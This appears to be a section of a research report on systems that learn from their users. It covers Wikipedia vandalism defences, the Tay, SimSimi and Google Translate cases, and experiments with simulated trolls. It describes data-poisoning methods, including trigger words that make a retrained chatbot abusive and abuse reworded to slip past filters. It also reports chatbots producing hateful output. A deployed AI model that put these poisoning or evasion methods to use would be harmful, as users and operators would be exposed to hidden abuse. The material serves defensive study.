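An error may also be more persuasive when an AI assistant repeats it than when it appears in Wikipedia. *Simulated Wikipedia seen as less credible than ChatGPT and Alexa in experiment* (Bayer, 2024) summarises two experiments in which 1,222 people rated the credibility of information, some of it partly inaccurate, presented through imitations of Wikipedia, ChatGPT and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. People found identical text less credible when it looked like a Wikipedia article. They may distrust Wikipedia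 because anyone can edit it, without considering that the assistant's information may have come from there.

### Bots, patrols and what they cost newcomers

Wikipedia developed its present defences over time. *It took me years to write it* (2023), a blog post by Magnus, reports a talk in which the computer scientist Jim Hendler said that people came to accept Wikipedia partly because its editors changed how they worked. One prompt was the article on the journalist John Seigenthaler, which for months falsely connected him with the Kennedy assassinations. Techdirt (2020) lists the changes that followed, which included allowing only registered users to create pages and adopting a special policy for biographies of living people.

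Bots that revert vandalism came into wide use at about the same time, in June 2006. Priedhorsky and colleagues found that the chance of seeing a damaged article grew exponentially until then and dropped noticeably afterward, but they had only four months of later data and did not claim a lasting effect. Their analysis of damage suggests that such bots can easily detect the deletion of a whole article and can search for obscenities, but are much worse at detecting the errors that mislead people, such as a changed date or an inserted "not".

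People are better at those, but there are many edits to check. Priedhorsky and colleagues calculated that having a person look at each edit within seconds would take about 28,000 people working five minutes a day, assuming 280,000 edits a day and 30 seconds per edit. Patrolling only new articles is more manageable, and Kumar and colleagues found that patrollers reached 80% of them within an hour and 95% within a day. Even so, 2,692 hoaxes got past the editors who checked them.

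Wikipedia could also hold back edits until someone approves them, which would turn live learning into a form of batch learning. Priedhorsky and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that review after publication eventually produces the same quality as review before it. Until an error is corrected, though, it can still harm the person it describes, as in Seigenthaler's case, and mislead anyone who reads the article. Prior review also makes every honest contributor wait, and the wait might be long on pages with little activity.

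Checks of all kinds affect new users most, because new users look like hoaxers. Kumar and colleagues found 960 articles that editors had flagged as hoaxes and then cleared. In a sample of these, about a quarter came from people who had registered within the previous hour. The share was the same for successful hoaxes, but only 3% for genuine articles that nobody flagged. Wrongly flagged articles also had few links and little formatting, presumably because their authors had not learned how to add them. Kumar and colleagues warn that deleting such an article could discourage its author from contributing again. Their program for checking whether a flag was justified might save some of these articles, though it also relies partly on how experienced the author is.

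The same difficulty arises in Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister project, which stores facts as separate statements, much as ConceptNet does. Other websites and programs use these statements directly, so one altered value can appear in many places. Statements have little surrounding text that could reveal vandalism, so software has to rely heavily on who made the edit. *Vandalism Detection in Wikidata* (2016), by Stefan Heindorf and colleagues, describes a detector that scores each edit using 47 features of its content and context. Given a random vandalised edit and a random good one, it would score the vandalised edit higher 99.1% of the time, compared with 86.5% for Wikidata's existing rule-based filter.

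Even a detector with a score like that can produce many false alarms, because vandalism is rare. If 200 of 100,000 edits are vandalism, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the good edits, it will flag 180 bad edits and 998 good ones. *Debiasing Vandalism Detection Models at Wikidata* (Heindorf et al., 2019) showed that false alarms tend to fall on anonymous and new users. It reports a bias ratio that compares the scores of harmless edits by these users with those of harmless edits by established users. The ratio was 310.7 for the group's own earlier detector and 11.9 for a redesigned model, which still ranked vandalism above good edits 96.3% of the time. An operator can therefore treat newcomers much more fairly without giving up most of the detector's ability to find vandalism, though a ratio of 11.9 is still far from equal treatment.

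AI-written text weakens some of these checks. For *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff ran detection software on English articles created in August 2024. At a setting that flagged 1% of articles written before ChatGPT, the software flagged over 5% of the new ones. In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors adopted a rule that lets administrators delete an article without the usual discussion if it shows clear signs of unreviewed AI output, such as references that don't exist or leftover remarks addressed to the chatbot's user.

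That rule catches careless people, but someone who deletes the chatbot's remarks and checks that the references exist will get past it. A language model can also now supply in seconds the length, links and formatting that distinguished successful hoaxes from failed ones. An account's history and the date of a subject's first mention elsewhere are harder to fake, so patrollers will probably have to rely on them more, though honest newcomers also do badly on these signs.

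## Case reports of public chatbots taught by their users

Companies that run chatbots rarely publish anything like Wikipedia's edit history, which shows who added a false sentence and when. When users teach a chatbot something harmful, outsiders have to work out what happened from screenshots, company statements and the accounts of the people it hurt.

### Tay's first day

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to research conversation. According to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, Microsoft told website visitors that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" and promised a more personalised experience as a result.

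Timestamps on saved tweets show that Tay called humans "super cool" on its first evening, told a user about twelve hours later that it hated everybody, and within another three hours tweeted that Hitler was right. Microsoft took it offline less than 24 hours after the launch. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* adds that Microsoft removed some of the worst tweets, and that Tay had prewritten replies for a few sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner after a police officer put him in a chokehold.

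On 25 March Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, apologised. Lee wrote that Microsoft had built in a lot of filtering and stress-tested Tay, and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a spokesperson had already told reporters that users were abusing Tay's "commenting skills". Microsoft said it would not bring Tay back until it could better anticipate malicious intent. Five days later, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test. Tay tweeted about drugs before Microsoft withdrew it again.

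### What Tay repeated and what it may have learned

Users discovered that if they told Tay to repeat after them, it would tweet whatever they typed. Many of the offensive tweets were produced this way. They were harmful because anyone on Twitter could read them, but they don't show that Tay had learned anything. A program can repeat a sentence without storing it, in which case the next user gets the same replies as before.

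Other tweets are harder to explain. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up, though nobody had dictated that answer. eWeek reports that Tay began by parroting users and ended up generating offensive tweets of its own. These could have come from what trolls had taught it that day, from the text Microsoft used to build it, or from how the program reacted to the wording of each message.

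Tay's tweets about feminism are, on their own, weak evidence of what caused them. On 24 March it tweeted that it hated feminists and also tweeted "i love feminism now". The contradiction would be odd if trolls had taught it a fixed hostility, and it suggests that each user's own words steered the reply. But a chatbot that reuses many people's sentences, as Cleverbot does, would also contradict itself.

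In *Tay*, a BBC report, Dave Lee noted that Microsoft's apology did not explain the vulnerability. Microsoft also never disclosed whether Tay updated itself live or in batches, or whether what one user taught it affected its replies to others. The promise of a "personalized" experience would fit a system that kept each user's lessons separate. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, called Tay an experiment in "real-time machine learning", but that was a journalist's description from before the apology. To find out whether lessons spread between users, someone would have to compare Tay's answers to the same harmless questions before and after the trolls arrived, using accounts that had never talked to it. Microsoft could have done something like this from its logs, but it published no such analysis.

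Users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to publish abuse within a day, and people often cite it as the standard example of poisoning. However, the public evidence doesn't show how much of that abuse Tay had learned. Tay also tweeted about drugs when Microsoft accidentally put it back online, but those tweets don't settle the question because Microsoft never said whether it had cleared what Tay had stored.

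### Whether Microsoft should have seen it coming

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, argue that Microsoft had no excuse. Developers of ordinary software understand the code well enough to explain a fault, but they can't confidently predict what software will do if it keeps learning from the public. The three had published a similar warning in 2008. In their view, Microsoft should have recognised that Tay might do something unexpected and reduced that risk before the release, even if it did not predict this particular attack.

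Miller and colleagues suggest that Microsoft could have started with volunteers and controlled what they said to Tay, as a university ethics board would probably have required. Microsoft could also have designed Tay to weigh the credibility of the people teaching it. They also point to Candid, a social media platform whose software learned to score users' posts and held back the worst. Like Tay, that software learned from public conversation, but it never published sentences of its own.

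At the very least, they write, people should have monitored Tay during its first 24 hours, so that the public never saw the offensive tweets and the trolls could not tell whether they had succeeded. This would work only if somebody checked every tweet before it went out. Tay reportedly sent about 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, or 100 a minute. Checking each one for ten seconds would take about 17 people working at once. Microsoft could easily have afforded that for a day, though perhaps not for a year.

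Such a general warning gives a developer little to act on, however. If learning software can always go wrong in some unforeseen way, no amount of private testing would make it safe to release, and without a release the developer would never find out how the public treats it. *The Lesson of Microsoft's Tay*, SoS-VO's summary of a ZDNet article, says that technology companies have to experiment because they are bad at predicting what customers will do. It says that before releasing anything, they should imagine the worst that could happen, have testers try to cause something even worse, and fix what they find.

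Microsoft also had some grounds for confidence, because in 2014 it had released a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China. Santa Clara University quotes a *New York Times* report that millions of young Chinese people exchanged messages with it every day, and says some of the coverage called it nicer than Tay. XiaoIce is evidence that a public chatbot need not turn out as Tay did. But it served a different public in another language, so its success was a poor guide to how English-speaking Twitter users would behave.

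The reply justifies experimenting in public, but it defends this experiment less well, because it also calls for hostile testing first. Peter Lee wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. Microsoft has not explained what the vulnerability was. If it was the repeat command, a tester trying to embarrass the company would have found it in minutes. If it was something subtler, the oversight is easier to forgive.

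### SimSimi and the names of children

Users teach SimSimi, a South Korean chatbot that dates from 2002, by entering a message and the reply it should give. It doesn't learn from the chat itself. The Next Web's *This obscure Korean bot has quietly turned into a swearing machine* (2016) explains that SimSimi looks up each message in a database of replies and shows one of them at random. When another user types the same message, SimSimi may show them the reply it was taught, according to a guide for parents from Aston-on-Trent school in England.

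Suppose a pupil teaches the chatbot to reply to a classmate's full name with an insult. When the classmate types in their own name, as people tend to do, the chatbot, a cheerful yellow cartoon character, replies with the insult and doesn't show who wrote it. A common message such as "hello" has replies from people all over the world, so one nasty reply will seldom appear. But only people who know an eleven-year-old are likely to teach replies to that child's name, so a few bullies can supply most of them. If they have taught three insults and a friend, who can't delete them, adds one compliment, the child will still see an insult three times out of four.

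HerFamily (2017) reported on 27 March that the chatbot SimSimi was the most downloaded app in Ireland on Apple's charts and the second most downloaded on Google's, and that schools were writing to parents about it. Catherine Flanagan, a teacher in Dublin, told the BBC that primary school pupils typed in their names and could not understand where the replies had come from. Some replies called a child fat or ugly, and some mentioned things that only classmates would know. Flanagan's son Jake, who was 15, recalls in BBC's *SimSimi* that the replies to one friend's name were inside jokes at first, but within a couple of days the friend found something mean every time he looked.

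A reply in SimSimi's database is hidden until somebody types the words that trigger it, whereas a false sentence on Wikipedia is visible to anyone who reads the article. Even the reply's target may therefore not know it exists. Twiss Green school (2017) told parents that children who don't use the app don't know what it says about them, so bullies tend to tell them. The app let users report a reply as, for example, explicit or violent, but the school could not find out what happened after a report.

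The developer knew that people misused the teaching feature. The City's *The digital playground bully* (2017) quotes the app's Windows store description, which said that its replies were "totally taught by users and not intended by the developer", and that some abusers were making the app say nasty words. This disclaimer did nothing to protect the children whose names were in the database.

SimSimi stopped working in the Republic of Ireland on 29 March. The Irish Times' *SimSimi app linked to bullying suspends access to Irish users* reported that users there saw the message "I do not talk in Ireland for a while". A researcher at Dublin City University's anti-bullying centre told the Wexford Echo (2017) that people could still download the app, but that it answered only with this message and a quotation, often about being nice to one another.

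The suspension applied only in the Republic of Ireland. Children in Northern Ireland could still use SimSimi, and police in County Down warned parents about it after getting "quite the surprise" within two minutes of trying it. International Business Times UK's *What is SimSimi?* says it also remained available in the rest of the United Kingdom. Unless the company had also deleted the replies, someone in Belfast could presumably have typed in a Dublin child's name and read the same insults. The company did not respond to The Irish Times or the BBC, so nobody outside it knows whether it deleted them.

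Filters can help, but users get round them by misspelling words. A detection method designed to cope with such tricks, based on patterns in 6.25 million exchanges from SimSimi's logs, recognised offensive language better than existing models did, but this result doesn't show how much abuse SimSimi's filters kept from its users. Bullies can also do without offensive words. Most filters would allow "wets the bed", which is cruel only because the chatbot says it in reply to a particular person's name.

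### Suspicious translations

In 2014 Google invited users to help improve Google Translate by clicking a pencil icon, editing a translation and submitting it. eWeek's *Google Asks Language Lovers to Help Refine Translate Services* quotes Google's plan to incorporate the corrections. Unlike SimSimi, the system included review, and volunteers in Google's Translate Community could judge other people's suggestions.

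One suspected case of abuse occurred during the Hong Kong protests of June 2019. When someone typed "I am sad to see Hong Kong become part of China", Google Translate offered a Chinese sentence in which "sad" had become "happy". Screenshots spread quickly, and one student said the mistranslation was deliberate. The news agency AFP reproduced the error in its own test, but it was gone about an hour later, according to an AFP report carried by Hong Kong Free Press (2019). The report mentioned that users could suggest translations, which would let someone introduce such an error deliberately, but it did not establish that anyone had done so.

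Taiwan News found similar results with anti-communist slogans. "Down with the Communist Bandits" was translated into Chinese as living with them, and most of the more than 60 commenters blamed the volunteers. But "Down with the 50-cent Party", an insult to paid supporters of the Chinese government, became "Party with 50 cents", which looks more like a software error in handling the word "with" than like propaganda.

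An innocent process can also produce output that looks malicious. A journalist found that Google Translate turned the French "le chef" into the German "der Führer" and marked the translation as verified. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Google denied that extremists had infiltrated the Translate Community and explained that the program had translated "chef" into English as "leader", then "leader" into German as "Führer". The explanation is plausible, though the "verified" mark suggests that a check had also failed.

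Experts can disagree about the cause of an error even when it looks deliberate. Google Translate once rendered a Ukrainian news site's references to Russia as "Mordor", the evil realm in *The Lord of the Rings*, and Google took a day to fix the translations. A Google spokesman called this a technical glitch, but a security specialist interviewed by HowStuffWorks did not believe that explanation.

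Google (2024) announced in March that it had turned off the Contribute feature, citing improvements in its systems and not mentioning abuse. In Slator's *Google Translate Shuts Down Contribute*, Adam Bittlingmayer, a former Google Translate engineer, said that the translation field had so far failed to make use of human feedback. A volunteer who had worked on Fulfulde, a West African language with about 37 million speakers, wondered whether that effort had been wasted. The organised community is gone, but users can still rate a translation as poor and suggest a better one, according to Google's *Submit Translate feedback*.

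Strange political translations have continued without the volunteers. OECD's *Google Translate Malfunctions Yield Inflammatory Translations* (2025) records translations to and from Chinese that included phrases about Chinese people at risk of being killed. OECD's *Google Translate Mistranslates Korean Cultural Terms, Causing Controversy* (2026) describes complaints that Google Translate had changed Dokdo, the Korean name for some disputed islands, to Takeshima, the Japanese name. There is no evidence that users taught it either error. If such errors occur without volunteers, the 2019 errors are weaker evidence that volunteers were to blame.

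### How the errors came to light

| | Live or reviewed? | Who saw the error | Who found it | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Probably live, but Microsoft never said | Anyone on Twitter | Twitter users and journalists; Microsoft's own monitoring is unknown | Deleted some tweets and withdrew Tay |
| SimSimi | Apparently live, with user reports afterwards | Anyone who typed the same name | Pupils, then teachers and parents | Suspended the service in one country; the fate of the replies is unknown |
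| Google Translate, Hong Kong phrase | Reviewed, if a user suggested it | Anyone who translated that phrase | Users who shared screenshots | Corrected it in about an hour; closed Contribute five years later |

The public noticed all three problems, and there is no sign that any of the companies noticed first. Miller and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether Microsoft acted because of Tay's tweets or because people on Twitter objected to them. Google could correct one phrase and keep its service running. Microsoft and SimSimi switched off the whole service for some or all of their users, which works quickly and doesn't require finding the bad lessons, but also takes the service away from everyone who had used it properly. Later public chatbots, such as Meta's BlenderBot 3 (2022), learned in batches from the conversations they collected.

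The SimSimi case shows that what a stranger teaches a chatbot can reach a particular child through a shared database, and it documents each step. But nobody counted how many of the names that Irish children typed in produced abuse. Without that number, a school can't tell from the case whether one pupil in five was a target or one in five hundred. More press reports would not supply it, because journalists have no reason to write about a chatbot whose users taught it polite replies, and they can't write about abuse that nobody found.

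Tay's closest recent counterpart is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and gave a more specific explanation than Microsoft had. It said that for 16 hours outdated code, which it had since removed, had made Grok's replies susceptible to users' posts on X, including extremist ones, and that the fault lay outside the underlying model. By this account, Grok had echoed its users without learning from them. In contrast, user ratings had helped to change the model itself in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew three months earlier.

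## Controlled experiments on chatbots that learn from conversation

Outsiders can't tell how much of its abusive language Tay learned, because Microsoft never published what users had taught it. In an experiment, researchers record or supply everything a chatbot learns from, so they can compare its replies before and after it learned.

In most of these experiments, a chatbot talks to users, some of whom are trolls, and learns from the conversations. The researchers then test it on new messages. By changing only the share of trolls, or only the filter that selects what the chatbot learns from, they can measure the effect of each. The trolls are usually simulated, and they mostly teach the chatbot abusive language, which is easier to recognise than a false fact.

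### Users who police one another's lessons

*Did I Say Something Wrong?* (Chkroun and Azaria, 2018) describes Safebot, a chatbot that learns replies from its users and gives them to everyone. If someone objects to a reply, for example by saying "Watch your language", Safebot moves it to a list of malicious lessons. It then refuses new lessons that resemble those on the list, so catching one troll should make the next easier to stop. The first trial had only four participants. One played a troll and taught Safebot 52 replies, most of them offensive. The next participant objected to several. The last tried to teach two more offensive replies, and Safebot refused one of them.

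In a larger test, reported in *A Safe Collaborative Chatbot for Smart Home Assistants*, Chkroun and Azaria (2021) recruited 192 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The first 93 talked to a "reckless" version that ignored objections, and taught it 564 replies. The researchers copied these replies into Safebot so that both versions started with the same set. Of the remaining participants, 52 then talked to Safebot and 47 to the reckless version.

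People found Safebot more interesting and enjoyable than the reckless version, but not less offensive. On a seven-point scale, where a higher score meant more offensive language, Safebot scored 2.11 and the reckless version 1.74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chkroun and Azaria suggest that people spent longer discussing an offensive reply with Safebot, whereas users of the reckless version changed the subject. They also report that Safebot became less offensive during the experiment while the reckless version became more so. The design should produce this result, but the evidence is weak because about fifty people rated each version.

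The experiment also had few trolls. The instructions invited people to teach rude replies, but only 16 of the 192 did. One participant wrote, "I am not going to teach a computer offensive or derogatory speech." Users correctly flagged just nine replies as offensive, so there was little data for the list of malicious lessons.

Early lessons had far more influence than later ones. The first four participants taught 22 replies, which the chatbot later used 314 times. A troll who arrived on the first day could therefore do much more damage than one who arrived a month later.

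Trolls can also mislead Safebot by flagging good replies. Safebot may then put those replies on the malicious list, refuse similar ones from other people and count the flags against the helpers who taught them. To prevent this, the 2021 version counts how often it has used a reply without complaint and subtracts ten for each complaint. It investigates the reply only when the count reaches zero. A reply that has been used 30 times without complaint can therefore receive two complaints without being investigated, while a new reply can be investigated after one.

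False flags are also more dangerous because Safebot deletes everything a user has taught if two different people get two of that user's replies marked as malicious. Two troll accounts could erase a helper's whole contribution, including old replies nobody had complained about. Chkroun and Azaria acknowledge that even a small number of such trolls could make Safebot forget all it has learned. Their instructions invited people to teach bad replies, not to flag good ones, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the safeguards work.

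### A chatbot that asks what it should have said

Safebot stores each lesson as a separate reply. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a "self-feeding" chatbot that stores lessons in its model weights through periodic retraining. During a conversation, it estimates from the user's messages whether the user is satisfied. If the user seems satisfied, their words become an example for the chatbot to imitate. If they write something like "What are you talking about?", the chatbot apologises, asks what it should have said, and later trains on the answer.

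The researchers tested whether the chatbot could pick out, from 20 candidates, the reply a person had given. A version trained on 20,000 examples of people talking to each other was right 30.3% of the time. Adding 60,000 messages from satisfied users and 60,000 answers to the chatbot's question raised this to 39.7%. With 131,000 of the original examples instead of 20,000, the same additions raised accuracy only from 44.7% to 46.3%. Adding 20,000 answers helped about as much as adding 60,000 messages from satisfied users. The answers were probably more useful because each dealt with a mistake the chatbot had just made.

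Training the chatbot on its own replies lowered its accuracy from 30.3% to 19.3%. When it used only the replies that users seemed happy with, accuracy still fell to 22.7%. Hancock and colleagues avoided this by having the chatbot imitate only what people wrote. NELL, the program that read the web, had a similar problem when it learned from its own mistaken beliefs.

The researchers did not add trolls to this experiment. The users were paid workers, and some of them misunderstood the instructions or gave poor answers, which the researchers left in the training data. The gains therefore show that the method can tolerate ordinary carelessness. It has no obvious protection against malice, because it checks whether users seem satisfied but not whether their words are fit to repeat, so a troll's abusive message could pass if it sounded satisfied.

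### How much abuse it takes

Cheruvu and colleagues tested how trolls affect this kind of retraining. They used two small chatbots, one they built from the language model BART and one from Facebook's BlenderBot family. Other chatbots played the honest users, and automated trolls added abuse to a chosen share of the conversations. After retraining, the researchers sent each chatbot 1,000 ordinary messages and 1,000 abusive ones, and counted its toxic replies. The table gives averages over five runs in which the trolls' abuse responded to what the chatbot had just written.

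| Conversations with abuse | BART chatbot, ordinary messages | BART chatbot, abusive messages | BlenderBot, ordinary messages | BlenderBot, abusive messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.6% | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9.6% | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 37.8% | 2.7% | 24.4% |
| 30% | 22.0% | 60.5% | 7.6% | 40.1% |

When 1% of conversations contained abuse, a polite user would hardly have noticed any change, but a user who swore at the BART chatbot would have received a toxic reply about one time in ten. An operator who tested the new version only with polite messages would have missed most of the damage. The true rates were probably higher, because the software that counted toxic replies missed about a third of the toxic messages in its own test.

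The chatbots learned less from abuse unrelated to the conversation. At the 30% level, random abusive tweets led the BART chatbot to give toxic replies to only 1.5% of ordinary messages, compared with 22.0% in the table. BlenderBot was less affected. The researchers suspect this is because its developers had trained it on conversations chosen to show qualities such as empathy, but the two chatbots also differ in size and design, so the experiment can't confirm that explanation.

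Trolls could also make a particular word trigger the abuse. With 30% of conversations affected, the BART chatbot gave toxic replies to about 90% of messages that contained the word and to only 3% of those that didn't. An operator who did not know the word would see few toxic replies, just as an insult about a child in SimSimi stays hidden until somebody types that child's name.

The researchers then tested defences at the 30% level. With a filter that removed toxic examples before training, the BART chatbot gave toxic replies to 5.9% of abusive messages, down from 60.5%, and no longer gave any to ordinary messages. Adding a second filter, on the chatbot's outgoing replies, lowered the rate for abusive messages to 5.4%.

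These filters worked much less well once the trolls reworded their abuse to avoid detection. With the training filter alone, the chatbot gave toxic replies to 36.7% of abusive messages and 8.0% of ordinary ones. Adding the second filter, which had seemed to add little against trolls who did not disguise their abuse, reduced these figures to 18.2% and 1.7%.

A filter also needs training on the kinds of abuse it will encounter. One that the researchers trained only on insults caught 70% of the toxic examples meant for the BART chatbot, compared with 97% for a filter trained on many kinds of abuse. None of these filters would stop the shop employee's 14-day rule, because it is politely worded.

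### Judging the message and judging the user

A filter can also be based on who is teaching. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test called SafetyMix to compare the two approaches. In SafetyMix, a program learns to judge whether a message is safe or offensive, and a chatbot could use it to check its replies before sending them. Users supply the messages and label each one "safe" or "unsafe". In each run, the program learned from about 200 messages, roughly ten per user, and the researchers then tested it on 1,000 correctly labeled messages.

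In most runs, half the users were trolls of a single type. Ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time. Lazy trolls labelled 80% of their messages at random. Some trolls marked everything safe, and others marked everything unsafe. "Gaslight" trolls sent only hard-to-recognise offensive messages, such as ones without swear words, and marked them all safe.

The program's error rate was 4% when every user was a helper and 31% with ordinary trolls. The researchers knew which labels were wrong, and removing them all lowered the rate to 8%, which is about the best any filter could achieve. The rate was still above 4% because the program had fewer messages left to learn from.

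A real operator doesn't know which labels are wrong. The filters therefore use a model trained on part of the data to predict the labels of the rest, and flag each message whose label differs from the prediction. Filtering by example removes the flagged messages. Filtering by user removes every message from users with too many flagged messages. A combined filter removes the most suspicious users completely, then the flagged messages from everyone else.

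| Filter | Helpers only | Ordinary trolls | Lazy trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% |
| By example | 5% | 19% | 8% | 31% |
| By user | 6% | 23% | 13% | 38% |
| By user and example | 5% | 12% | 8% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of wrong labels | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Ju and colleagues conclude that user-based methods work best, but removing all of a suspected troll's messages did worse than removing individual messages, with an error rate of 23% against 19%. Removing an ordinary troll also discards the one in five of their labels that are correct, and removing a helper by mistake discards everything that person taught. The combined filter avoids much of this loss. A gentler method, which scores each message partly by itself and partly by the same user's other messages, had an error rate of 15%.

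A hypothetical example shows why a user's history helps. Suppose the checking program is wrong 20% of the time. It will disagree with 20% of a helper's labels and 68% of an ordinary troll's, because it either catches a wrong label (0.8 × 0.8) or wrongly rejects a correct one (0.2 × 0.2). A filter that judged each label separately would therefore accept about a third of the troll's labels and reject a fifth of the helper's. If the filter instead looked at ten labels from each user and flagged anyone with five or more disagreements, it would catch about 94% of ordinary trolls and wrongly flag only about 3% of helpers, assuming the program's mistakes are independent.

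All three filters in the table raised the error rate slightly when there were no trolls, because they removed some of the helpers' correct labels. The filters are still worth using if trolls are common, but an operator with very few trolls might do better without one.

No method lowered the error rate when the trolls were gaslight trolls. The three filters in the table made it worse than no filter at all, and the best of the other methods only matched it. Ju and colleagues think part of the reason is that no helper supplied hard, offensive messages with the correct label, so the checking program had no example of what was wrong. Failure to detect the trolls can't be the whole explanation, because the filter by user removed 63% of the gaslight trolls' bad lessons and nothing from helpers, yet the error rate still rose to 38%, which the researchers don't explain.

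### Real users of BlenderBot 3

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot that Meta put on a public website for US adults in August 2022. Users could give each reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and choose a reason for a thumbs down, such as "Rude / Inappropriate". Meta planned to filter the data by user and then retrain the model in large batches.

Ju and colleagues checked their methods on 527 messages that real users had sent to this chatbot in 81 conversations. Three paid workers judged whether each message was a good response. A filter that also used the user's other messages identified bad ones more accurately than one that assessed each message alone. This supports the result from SafetyMix, but the sample is small. The check also tested only detection, so it doesn't show whether retraining a chatbot on the filtered data would have improved it.

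A later project did retrain the chatbot. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 228,000 conversations from the site's first three and a half months. The researchers called a conversation adversarial if a safety program had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about 26% of the conversations qualified. This makes the 30% level in the toxicity experiment more plausible, although most messages in these adversarial conversations could still be harmless.

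Users' feedback was informative but often wrong. Paid workers rated as good 90% of the replies that users had liked and 82.5% of those that received no feedback, but also 46% of those that users had flagged as inappropriate. Some of these flags may have come from trolls, and others from users with stricter standards than the workers. Either way, a system that treated every flag as correct would have discarded many good replies, which is the weakness that Chkroun and Azaria recognised in Safebot.

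Xu and colleagues used the workers' judgements and the users' feedback to train a program that scores messages. They then trained a new version of the chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, to produce messages like those that scored high and avoid ones like those that scored low. Evaluators rated 94.4% of its replies as good, up from 85.3% for the original, and it also gave safer replies in difficult conversations. This is better evidence than any simulation that a chatbot can improve by learning from a public that includes real trolls. But the improvement also depended on paid workers, whose judgements the researchers could use to check the users' feedback. Comparing the two versions doesn't show how much of the gain came from excluding what the trolls taught.

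### When most of the teachers are trolls

The filters in SafetyMix compare each label with what the other users seem to believe, so they work only if enough users are helpers. In *Learning to love diligent trolls*, Ilagan (2023) looked for a method that would work even if most users were trolls. Like Dawid and Skene's method, Ilagan's method estimates reliability from the labels that different users give to the same messages, and it sorts those messages into two groups.

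Ilagan simulated 50 users and gave each of 200 messages to five of them. Helpers mislabeled messages 5% of the time. "Diligent" trolls reversed 80% or 95% of their labels, and "lazy" trolls chose the same share of their labels at random. The method recovered the correct labels with high accuracy when 90% of the users were diligent trolls who reversed 95% of their labels, but it did badly when the same number were lazy trolls, sometimes worse than a simple majority vote.

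This makes sense because the method can count a consistent liar's answers in reverse. Under the weights from the theory section, a user who is right 95% of the time has a weight of about 2.9. A diligent troll, who reverses 95% of their labels, is right only 5% of the time and has a weight of −2.9, which is just as informative. A lazy troll, who labels 95% of messages at random, is right 52.5% of the time and has a weight of 0.1. About 29 lazy trolls would all have to agree to provide as much evidence as one diligent troll. And if 45 of the 50 users are lazy trolls, about 58% of the messages have no label from a helper.

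Without a filter, lazy trolls did less harm than ordinary ones in SafetyMix, producing an error rate of 16% rather than 31%. The results are consistent because the harm depends on how the system uses the labels. Reversed labels do more damage if the system takes them at face value, but random labels do more if it can recover the correct labels from reversed ones. A troll who understood Ilagan's method would therefore answer at random.

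As with Dawid and Skene's method, the labels alone don't determine which of the two groups is the safe one. Ilagan assumes that the larger group is safe, reasoning that a decent chatbot says something acceptable more than half the time. The assumption held in the experiments, where 70% or 90% of the messages were safe. In a small batch that happened to contain mostly offensive messages, the method would get nearly every label backwards.

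The method also required each user to label about 20 messages. On a real service, some of these would come from other people's conversations, which raises privacy problems. The method can't use anyone who gives every message the same label, so it would have to discard trolls who mark everything safe. Ilagan did not compare it directly with the SafetyMix filters.

Two papers support the need for an outside reference. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) presents a system that learns how far to trust each person whose preferences it trains on, and reverses the preferences of anyone who consistently opposes the rest. The system still needs a reliable majority to tell which preferences to reverse. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) concludes that if most of the people giving feedback are hostile in some situations, no way of combining their feedback can be enough, and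 the system needs external audits.

### What simulated trolls leave out

In SafetyMix, every troll has a history of about ten messages under one name, but a real troll can open a new account for each lesson. The filter then has only one label per account to judge, so judging users no longer has an advantage. Treating new accounts with suspicion would help, but it would also affect honest newcomers, as it does on Wikipedia. Cheruvu and colleagues did not model accounts.

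The trolls in SafetyMix also never change their behaviour when a filter catches them. A real troll could earn trust first and lie later. The trolls in the toxicity experiment did adapt their wording, which was enough to weaken every defence the researchers tried. SafetyMix's 12% is therefore probably optimistic for a public chatbot with determined trolls, though nobody has measured by how much.

These experiments also provide little evidence about persistence. Ju and colleagues trained their program once, and they note that they don't know whether errors would build up or correct themselves over repeated cycles of learning. A chatbot that has learned to be rude may attract more rude users, whose messages then enter the next batch of training data, or it may drive those users away if they no longer find it funny to be rude to it.

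The models in these experiments are also old. No one seems to have directly repeated SafetyMix or the toxicity experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, but researchers have returned to the idea of learning from ordinary conversation. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained models from the Qwen3 and Olmo3 families on 14,000 real conversations. Their method has the model reassess its previous answer after seeing the user's next message, then makes words that now seem less suitable less likely in future. Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on a common test of helpfulness and did not get worse on any of the other tests. A smaller model improved more on that test but got worse on difficult prompts.

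These conversations came from real users, so the method can evidently cope with some bad feedback. But the researchers did not add deliberately false feedback, and the learning rule does not check whether a complaint is honest. If a user told the shop's assistant that its correct answer of 30 days was wrong, and the model accepted the correction, the update would make the correct answer less likely.

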